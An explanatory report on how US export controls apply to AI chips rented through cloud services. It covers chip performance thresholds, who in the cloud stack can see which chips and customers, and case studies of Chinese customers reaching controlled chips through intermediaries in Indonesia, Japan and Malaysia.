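# How to tell whether a cloud workload runs on export-controlled chips

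## How a cloud service sits on top of chips, and which chips are controlled

Export controls on AI chips require a government license to ship certain powerful processors to particular countries or companies. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The processors are accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. For years the controls applied to hardware crossing borders, but a company can also use a chip it doesn't own by renting computing power over a network from someone else's data center. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the new rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, since November 19, 2026, US controls have also covered these rentals if the user is a company with its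 headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

To enforce such a rule, someone has to establish which chips ran a workload and for whom. This is difficult because providers design cloud services so that customers don't have to think about the underlying machines.

### From a typed question to a chip

A traveler might type a question into the chat window of an airline's app. The app sends the text to the airline's server, which adds instructions and forwards everything to a model API, a service that takes text and returns a model's output. The forwarded message includes the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the airline's account, but it ordinarily has no field for requesting a particular chip.

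The API's front end checks the key, counts the tokens (the words or pieces of words used to measure and bill usage) and passes the request to a managed platform. This platform is software that runs several copies of the model and starts or stops copies as traffic changes. It sends each request to a copy with spare capacity. These copies can run in different cities and on different makes of accelerator.

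Each copy runs inside a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software, including its own operating system. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and is lighter because it shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. The program inside detects the attached accelerators and uses them, regardless of which physical machine they are in.

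A scheduler put the container there. Schedulers keep a list of a cluster's machines and match jobs to them. If a job needs eight accelerators with a certain amount of memory, for example, the scheduler finds a server with eight of them free and records the assignment. The traveler's question doesn't pass through the scheduler. It goes to a container that the scheduler may have placed minutes or weeks earlier. Anyone who later wants to show which chips produced the answer therefore needs both the scheduler's log of where each copy ran and the platform's log of which copy took the request, and two different companies may hold them.

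The bottom layer is the server, which contains ordinary processors, network cards and, commonly, eight accelerators. A large model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so the platform spreads its weights (the numbers learned in training) over several, and all of them take part in producing each token. To keep them busy, the platform also runs many customers' requests together as a batch. The chips that produce the traveler's answer are therefore processing other customers' requests at the same time. The platform passes back only the text, a token count and perhaps the name of the model.

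A company that trains its own model uses a much lower layer of this stack. It usually rents whole machines, picks the type of accelerator from a price list, and can have the operating system report the chip model. Whoever controls the software beneath the operating system can falsify that report. Attestation, a statement signed by the chip itself, is meant to fix this weakness.

### Why the machines are out of sight

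The standard terms for cloud services come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It sorts services by how much the customer controls. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets processing, storage and networks and installs any software it likes, including operating systems. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the customer deploys its own applications using languages and tools the provider supports, while the provider manages the servers and operating systems. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's finished application through a browser or program interface. In all three, the provider controls the underlying infrastructure.

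A model API does not fit neatly into either SaaS or PaaS. It is a finished product reached through a program interface, which suggests SaaS, but its buyers are mostly developers. Simmon (2017) treats developers as the mark of PaaS in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST 800-145*, a draft guide to applying the NIST definition, but acknowledges that the sorting is partly subjective. For export controls, the label matters less than whether customers can choose their chips. IaaS customers can often choose a chip by name, while model API customers rarely can.

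Mell and Grance also listed five traits that make a service a cloud service, including resource pooling. The provider serves many customers from one stock of equipment and reassigns it as demand changes. The customer therefore "generally has no control or knowledge over the exact location" of what it uses, though it may be able to specify a country, a state or a data center. If each customer instead had a claim on a particular machine, that machine would stand idle whenever the customer wasn't using it, and the provider could not replace it, move the work elsewhere or offer extra capacity within minutes. Customers give up the choice of machine in return for lower prices and quick expansion. NIST's model therefore has a physical layer, which is the hardware, and above it an abstraction layer, which is the software that lets a provider divide and sell the hardware's capacity.

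So cloud customers normally don't know what hardware they are using, and this is not a sign that they or the provider have something to hide. It also determines who can give evidence. Simmon noted which party could confirm each NIST trait. A customer can check that a service is reachable and expands on demand, but only the provider can confirm pooling, because pooling happens inside the service and customers see only the interface through which they order capacity.

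Metering has a similar limit, because Mell and Grance require a cloud service to measure use only at a level of abstraction that suits the service. A bill for rented machines may list hours on a named type of server, but a bill for a model API lists tokens, which don't identify the chip that produced them.

### Who can see what

The word "provider" often covers several companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that one company may own the building, another the computers, others may handle physical and digital security, and yet another may use the computing power. This is partly why BIS split its data center program in two when it rewrote the program in January 2025. The table shows what each party can ordinarily see. A company that fills several rows can ordinarily see everything listed in them.

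| Party | The chip | The customer | The job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner (sometimes a leasing firm) | Model, serial numbers, purchase records, delivery address | The firm that leases the machines | Nothing, unless it also runs them |
| Data center operator | Racks and power draw; chip model if its staff install or repair servers | The firm that rents the space | Patterns of power use and network traffic |
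| Cloud provider | Model and location of every accelerator; which job ran on which machine | Account name, payment details, network address; true owner only after inquiry | Size, duration and traffic; contents only if it inspects them and has the means |
| Platform or model API operator | Chip type, if it rents whole machines; perhaps nothing if it buys from another platform | The account behind each key | Model, prompts, outputs, token counts |
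| Application maker | Usually nothing | Its own users | What users ask and receive |
| End customer | Usually nothing; chip type if it rents machines | Itself | Its own request and result |
| Regulator | What export filings, license applications and inspections contain | Whoever the applicants and providers report | What others report |

No party in the table knows all three things for certain. The cloud provider comes closest, but it is least certain about the customer's real identity and the content of the job. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. He adds that shell companies can conceal who owns a customer and that virtual private networks can mask where it connects from. Much of the opacity therefore comes from policy and from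 records that nobody keeps. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that US law did not require providers to record where their customers were or which chips those customers could use.

The regulator learns the most about chips when they are exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) covers license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau. It requires an independent US laboratory to test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance, and the applicant to list remote end users from eight named places, including China and Russia. The test results are good evidence of what left the country, but they don't show what the chips are used for later, and the list of users is only as reliable as the applicant's own inquiries.

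### Which chips are controlled

US law does not control chips by brand. It sorts them by performance, in an entry of the control list numbered 3A090; a companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips. The entry dates in its present form from October 2023, when BIS, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced an older set of criteria with two simpler paragraphs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full wording. Its central quantity is total processing performance, or TPP:

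TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the figure on the product sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. A chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that difference. If the results for different bit lengths still differ, the highest one counts. The TPP of a chip with several processing units is the sum of their TPPs.

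Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion operations per second for its H100 at 16 bits, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Product sheets often print a figure twice as large, which assumes the chip skips zeros ("sparsity"). The rule counts only dense operations, which include the zeros, so using the larger figure gives a TPP twice the correct value.

A chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. This threshold corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits, and chips from several makers are well above it. The rates below are rounded from the makers' product specifications, but none of the results is close enough to 4,800 for rounding to matter.

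| Chip | Maker | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 989 | 16 | 15,800 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 459 | 16 | 7,300 |
| TPU Ironwood | Google | 4,614 | 8 | 36,900 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 667 | 16 | 10,700 |

Smaller chips can qualify as well. A TPP of 1,600 is enough for 3A090.a if the chip also has a "performance density" of 5.92 or more, meaning TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of its advanced logic dies. Without this second test a buyer could assemble the same power from a larger number of small, efficient chips. Paragraph 3A090.b catches a middle band: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Google's small TPU v5e, at roughly 3,150, shows how the two paragraphs interlock. With less than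 about 530 square millimeters of such silicon it belongs under 3A090.a, and with more than that under 3A090.b. It would need nearly 2,000 square millimeters to escape both. Below 4,800 the two paragraphs apply only to chips that a maker designs or markets for data centers. (A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory. The November 2026 rule on remote access leaves it out, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.)

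A service that does not run on Nvidia hardware may still run on controlled chips. The entry expressly includes tensor processing units and application-specific integrated circuits, the categories to which Google's and Amazon's chips belong. BIS's January 2026 rule treats AMD's MI325X the same way as Nvidia's H200. US law can also apply to Chinese chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a law firm's bulletin, reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking US export controls.

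A controlled chip can still be exported legally. Its classification depends on the chip itself, but whether an export needs a license depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. In November 2026, BIS replaced a worldwide license requirement with narrower ones, according to Holland & Knight. The treatment of an export can also depend on the exact model. The January 2026 rule made exports from the United States to China and Macau eligible for case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and MI325X but not the B200.

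### When renting was not exporting

For most of the history of cloud computing, none of this applied to customers who only rented. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered a letter it had received in October 2008 about the legal status of grid and cloud services. In an advisory opinion that lawyers still cite, BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The EAR govern such transfers, so they do not cover the service. If the user then sent results abroad, the provider would not be the exporter, since the main benefit went to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

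The opinion had limits. A provider that sent a customer non-public software or manuals would be exporting them. A US person also needed a license to provide any service, including computing, knowing that it would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, but a provider that never looked at its customers' jobs would seldom have it.

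BIS at that time let exporters ship some computers without an individual license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them, remotely or in person. The inquirer had told BIS that cloud software looks for free machines dynamically, so nobody could determine whether a given user had reached one of those computers, and that the provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS accepted this and decided that the access restriction did not apply where a user might draw on many systems at once and it was "impossible to distinguish individual system access".

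As a technical finding, "impossible" was generous even then. BIS relied on the inquirer's own description, and software that assigns jobs to machines can also record the assignments. The word fits a customer or an outsider better than a provider that chooses to keep logs. It fits even less well when a customer rents several hundred identical accelerators for months, as firms that train large models often do.

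The legal reasoning lasted longer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended it to software that foreign users run on a US server without downloading it. In 2023 CSET wrote that export controls still did not stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips through a cloud provider. The November 2026 rule departs from this position for advanced chips. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant exception to guidance that still covers cloud computing in general.

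### Four separate questions

Once remote use counts, a provider or regulator has four questions to answer, and evidence on one often doesn't help answer the others.

Whether export controls apply to a workload depends on which chip ran it. That information is in purchase records and scheduler logs, low in the stack, and is hardest to get for someone who sees only a model's output.

BIS measures how much controlled computing power a customer had in aggregate TPP, the sum over all the controlled chips in a group. The November 2026 threshold of 12 million equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 B200s. Counting a customer's chips is easy when the customer rents whole servers, but harder when several customers' requests share one accelerator within the same second.

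An account name helps identify whom a workload runs for, but the rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and in some cases on another company that the customer serves. Chip measurements can't provide this information, so it has to come from corporate records and a know-your-customer check, in which the provider investigates who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do.

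The same accelerators can be used to train a large language model, answer questions with one, or rank videos for a social network. Tan observes that if controls depend on the content of the work as well as its volume, providers have to distinguish ordinary commercial use from high-risk training. A provider may have logs that identify every chip but, because of its own privacy policy, no record of what the customer computed on them.

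## Three purchases by Chinese customers: a cluster, a cloud account and model tokens

The further a cloud customer is from the hardware, the less you can learn about the chips from its contracts and invoices. Three Chinese customers bought access at different distances from the hardware. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, rented a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Shenzhen University bought an account on Amazon's cloud with access to servers with two named types of chip. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. US export rules allowed all three purchases at the time, because BIS did not restrict this kind of remote access until November 2026.

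### A cluster in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced INF Tech's chips in November 2025. According to PC Gamer's summary of the report, *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold 32 GB200 racks to an Indonesian telecoms company, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after Aivres helped it secure INF Tech as a customer. Representatives of INF's founder, Qi Yuan, took part in the negotiations, and INF signed the contract. The racks were in place by October 2025, and INF planned to use them to train models for finance and scientific research.

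PC Gamer also writes, mistakenly, that the servers ended up in China. The Journal's summary, reprinted in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), places the chips in Indonesia, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* places their operator in Jakarta. The location matters because shipping Blackwell chips to China without a license was illegal, while lawyers told the Journal that the Indonesian arrangement complied with US rules.

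A GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so 32 racks hold 2,304. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the cluster has an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold that BIS adopted a year later. Tan considers this enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too little to train a new one.

The invoice from Aivres to Indosat should list the product, the number of racks and probably their serial numbers. Indosat's customer contract should name INF Tech, whose Shanghai headquarters are easy to confirm. Indosat bought the racks for INF, so an inspector with both documents could tell which chips INF used and how many.

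They would not show what INF computed. INF told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls, but a rental contract can't confirm this, since the same racks can train a model to price bonds or a model for some other purpose. One contract also might not show all of a customer's computing power. Tan points out that a company can spread a training job over clusters in several data centers to hide its total.

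Inspur, a Chinese company that the US put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller. Aivres did not respond to the Journal. Nvidia said that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, and Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers go through the same regulatory checks. A former US export official told the Journal that a rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have let the government examine the buyers of such chips, but that the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, which left the checking to the companies.

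### Tencent and the missing name

When a customer rents chips through a third party, its name can be missing from the provider's records. Datasection, a data analytics company listed in Tokyo, began renting out AI clusters in 2025. The Financial Times, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent, the Chinese technology group, and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. The contracts cover only part of the stock, which includes the newer B300 as well as the B200, although Tan describes the deal as access to 15,000 B200s.

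Datasection is much more open about its hardware than about who uses it. Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, report an order for 1,250 servers with 10,000 B300s, to be installed in Sydney. According to W.Media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026), Datasection's accounts for the year to March 2026 attribute 30.5 billion yen of its 33.6 billion yen in revenue to NauNau Japan, a business partner in Tokyo. The accounts describe the company behind NauNau only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*, citing Barron's, reports that when Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, was asked about Tencent, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no".

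An inspector who had only the published accounts could therefore trace the purchase only as far as a Japanese company in Tokyo. To go further, the inspector would need NauNau's contract with its own customer, or Datasection's answer to a direct question. An auditor who doesn't know who is using the chips can still roughly estimate their number from an intermediary's payments and an hourly price per chip. According to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Datasection bought 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka on the strength of a three-year contract worth $406 million. If that contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the price is about $3.10 per chip per hour.

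Tencent also reportedly had a five-year lease on 100,000 chips from Oracle, a US cloud company. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern. ChinaTalk mentions no intermediary. If there was none, Oracle's contract named Tencent, and officials could object to the customer before any rule required a license.

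### Cloud accounts in public tenders

Chinese state bodies publish many of their purchases, first in a tender describing what they want and then in a notice naming the supplier. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), a Reuters review of more than 50 such documents, found at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS), and those that used it went through Chinese intermediaries. The table gives six cases from Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud for access*.

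| Buyer | What the papers name | Price (yuan) | Supplier | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | An account for servers with A100 and H100 chips | 200,000 | Yunda Technology | AWS |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | An account for clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | AWS |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | An overseas account for using the model Claude 3 | 600,000 | Not reported | AWS |
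| Southern University of Science and Technology | Four months on a server with eight A100s | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | Not reported |
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not reported | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | Not named |
| Sichuan University | 40 million Azure OpenAI tokens | Not reported | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Microsoft |

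Shenzhen University's March 2024 tender lists both the provider and the chips, which the US had barred from export to China. Reuters describes the project as unspecified. The university and Yunda did not respond to questions, and Amazon said AWS complies with all applicable US laws.

The price shows that the purchase was small. The Southern University of Science and Technology paid almost the same amount for four months on one server with eight A100s, or about 8.4 yuan per chip-hour. The 200,000 yuan would buy less time on a server with the more expensive H100s. An A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 at which a chip is controlled. Eight of them have an aggregate TPP of about 40,000, one three-hundredth of the November 2026 threshold.

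An inspector would need two sets of records to connect the university to particular machines: the tender papers, which link the university to Yunda, and Amazon's logs, which link an account to servers. If Yunda opened the account in its own name, Amazon's customer file might not mention the university. Public procurement in China revealed the connection, rather than any check by the provider. A private company buying the same account would have had no tender to publish.

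Even a tender that names chips does not prove that the buyer used them. The Fujian college's tender documents mention clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, but at 8.4 yuan per chip-hour, the college's 85,000 yuan would have paid for 4,000 chips for about two and a half hours. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that most of the money went to skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. Amazon had an interest in saying so, but the small payment makes its account plausible. The tender probably described what the provider could offer, not what the college would use. Some tenders don't lead to a purchase. Zhejiang Lab, a state-run research institute, published plans to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS computing and later said it had not gone ahead.

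Customers can also use a cloud account for services other than chip rental. The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, which helps Chinese companies with chip design, wanted its AWS account for access to Claude 3, a model made by Anthropic. Amazon sells access to such models through Bedrock, a service where the customer sends text and never rents a machine. Amazon told Baptista and colleagues that Anthropic's license agreement prohibits the use of Claude in China, through Bedrock or directly, but this contractual limit doesn't show which chips the service uses. An invoice that reads only "AWS account" could therefore be for renting eight A100s for a month, using a model or storing files.

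The largest request in the table is also the hardest to trace. The Suzhou institute wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 20 million, well over the later threshold. The papers name a supplier in Hefei but no cloud provider, and Reuters could not identify one. The chips may have been in China, which would raise the question of how they got there, or abroad, with the institute using them remotely. In May 2024, two months after the filing, the US put the institute's parent university on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, partly for acquiring US quantum technology that could help China's military.

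### From 40 million tokens to chip time

Sichuan University said in April 2024 that it was building a generative AI platform and buying 40 million tokens of Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. A May notice listed Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology as the supplier. The university, the supplier and Microsoft did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI said it does not support using its own services in China and that Microsoft sets the policies for Azure OpenAI.

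These papers give an inspector the buyer, the middleman, the service and a quantity, but no chip. The quantity can still be turned into a rough amount of chip time. For each token, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight (also called a parameter) in use. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any given token, so the relevant number is the active parameters. With an assumed 100 billion active parameters, the purchase comes to:

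40 million tokens × 2 operations × 100 billion parameters = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that an H100 reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or about 396 trillion. The time needed is then:

8 × 10¹⁸ operations ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 20,200 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours

So one H100 could process all 40 million tokens, roughly 30 million English words, in an afternoon. At the same 40% utilization, INF Tech's cluster has enough computing power to do it in about four seconds.

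Every input to this estimate except the number of tokens is a guess, and the buyer cannot find out the true values. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, its best-known model at the time. The estimate is proportional to the number of active parameters, so a model with 20 billion would need 1.1 hours and one with a trillion would need 56.

Utilization is just as uncertain. A chip can process the tokens of a prompt together, which keeps it busy, but it produces an answer one token at a time and fetches the weights from memory again for each step. Its utilization can then fall to a few percent unless the provider batches many customers' requests together. The buyer doesn't see the batch or know how Microsoft divided the work among its machines. At 5% utilization, the 100-billion-parameter model would need 45 hours.

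The original estimate of 5.6 hours would rise to about 18 on A100s and fall by about half on H100s calculating with 8-bit numbers. The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds little computation for short texts but a good deal for very long ones. A user couldn't resolve these uncertainties by timing the answers, because the delay also includes time spent on the network, in the queue and on other customers' work.

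Still, the purchase would be small even if these guesses were far off. A model with a trillion active parameters running at 5% utilization would need about 450 H100-hours, less than three weeks on one chip. Under the original assumptions, to keep the roughly 750 H100s of the November 2026 threshold busy, a customer would have to buy about 4 trillion tokens a month, 100,000 times what Sichuan University bought.

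Chip time is a poor measure of what the university got for its money, though. Someone who rents an H100 for 5.6 hours can't do much with it without a good model to run. The university bought the output of a model that had already taken a huge amount of computing to train. But the tokens gave it no control over the hardware, so it couldn't use them to train a model of its own design on Microsoft's chips, as INF Tech could on Indosat's.

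### Inspecting the machines at Megaspeed

If the paperwork is incomplete, an inspector can visit the data center. The US government and Nvidia both tried this with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out its computing power at sites across Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research institute, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

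Investigators suspected Megaspeed of diversion, in which chips it had bought for Southeast Asia physically went to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and carried out an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities in June, and that the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that a joint statement by the two departments in November 2026 announced no charges against the company. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026), it called itself "a compliant and legitimate company"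 and said there was no evidence of illicit transfers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia's own teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. He said they found nothing to substantiate the claims of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation. Nvidia's lawyer stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes.

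A visit of this kind can establish that a chip is in Malaysia on a certain day, but doing so for every chip is harder. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a Crypto News Navigator article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that Nvidia had identified "substantially" all of the products sent to Megaspeed and planned another visit. It also says that what Nvidia told Washington about Megaspeed's data centers differed from Megaspeed's own description.

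Even if the inspectors had opened every box and matched every serial number, they would not have learned who was using the machines. Megaspeed's largest customer was reportedly Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, whose engineers did not need to be in the building. The racks would look the same if the customer were a Malaysian bank. A finding of no diversion would also have been consistent with heavy use by a Chinese company. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* points out that Washington allowed such rentals for years.

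The evidence of Alibaba's role came from financial and corporate records. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company, in June 2024 as security for contractual obligations. Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing power in the region, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The same person said such prepayments were common in the industry.

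Those records identify a customer and suggest the size of its business, but they don't show that the customer did anything illegal. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in chip smuggling. Hindustan Times notes that the specific findings behind the decision are unclear. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips.

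Ownership is no easier to determine from inside a data center, because an inspector can't learn it by counting racks. C4ADS writes that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations were entirely outside China. Regulators would have to resolve this kind of dispute to apply a rule that depends on the location of a customer's ultimate parent.

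Bloomberg used documents alone to find restricted hardware in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang. The Straits Times carried the report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Chinese company had pledged a rack at the site as collateral for a bank loan, and the loan filing gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, and a model name matching a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack. How it reached Shanghai remains unclear, and the filing does not show that it passed through Megaspeed.

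Megaspeed said on November 12, 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left his country. A careful inventory could show whether any chips are missing. To find out who used the rest, the lawyers would also need Megaspeed's customer contracts and the logs of who connected to its servers.

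## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024), was a response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could learn who they were. It would therefore have covered rented servers with or without controlled chips. But it called for much of the information needed to enforce chip controls: who the customer is, what it is training and, perhaps, on which chips.

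The proposal appears never to have become a rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024), an entry in a database of federal rules, shows no final rule. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 called for customer identification, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training and the duties of foreign resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (White House, 2025), which removed the basis for those additions. Trump's own order remained in place, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists it, so BIS could still require customer identification.

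### What providers would have had to find out

The proposal would have required a provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the locations where it would use the service before opening an account. The provider would also have had to record the network addresses that the customer connected from. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would then have had to check this information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

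The proposal exempted accounts that belonged entirely to US persons. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud providers, web hosts and data centers, pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. According to the coalition, BIS estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey of banks that spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. Banks' reviews may well be more thorough than BIS had in mind, so the true cost is probably between the two estimates.

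These records would not always have revealed a Chinese parent company. The proposal defined beneficial owners as individuals, and a large listed company may have no individual who owns 25% of it. A provider could have recorded the name of an executive at a subsidiary but not the location of the group's headquarters, which the November 2026 rule depends on.

US providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers had their own identification programs. If Yunda was reselling Amazon's servers to Shenzhen University, for example, Yunda would have had to identify the university. Amazon would have had to give BIS a copy of Yunda's written program within ten days of a request, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that Yunda had not corrected a failing. But the university's details would ordinarily have stayed in Yunda's files.

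The proposal would not have covered the Jakarta cluster that INF Tech uses, because the machines belong to Indosat, an Indonesian company. It also left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two CSET analysts who commented on the proposal, supported customer identification but warned that malicious customers could move to foreign providers with weaker checks.

The AI provisions would have required a provider to file a report within 15 days of having "knowledge" of a deal that could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS would have inferred knowledge from willful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not have avoided the requirement by refusing to check its own records. The report would have included the customer's identity, the expected start and end dates and the estimated number of operations.

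The proposal might also have required disclosure of the chip used. It asked for "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which makes no sense as written. BIS probably meant the model of the primary AI accelerators used in the training run. But *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes an analysis by Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who read the clause as asking for the kind of AI model. Fist asked whether a French AI lab would want a US cloud company, often a direct competitor, to know what it was developing. If BIS did mean accelerators, this clause was the only part of the proposal that would have told the government which chip was used.

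### Which services count as infrastructure

These duties applied only to infrastructure as a service (IaaS). BIS defined an IaaS product as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications". Under this definition, the customer typically controls the operating systems, storage and deployed applications, but not most of the hardware.

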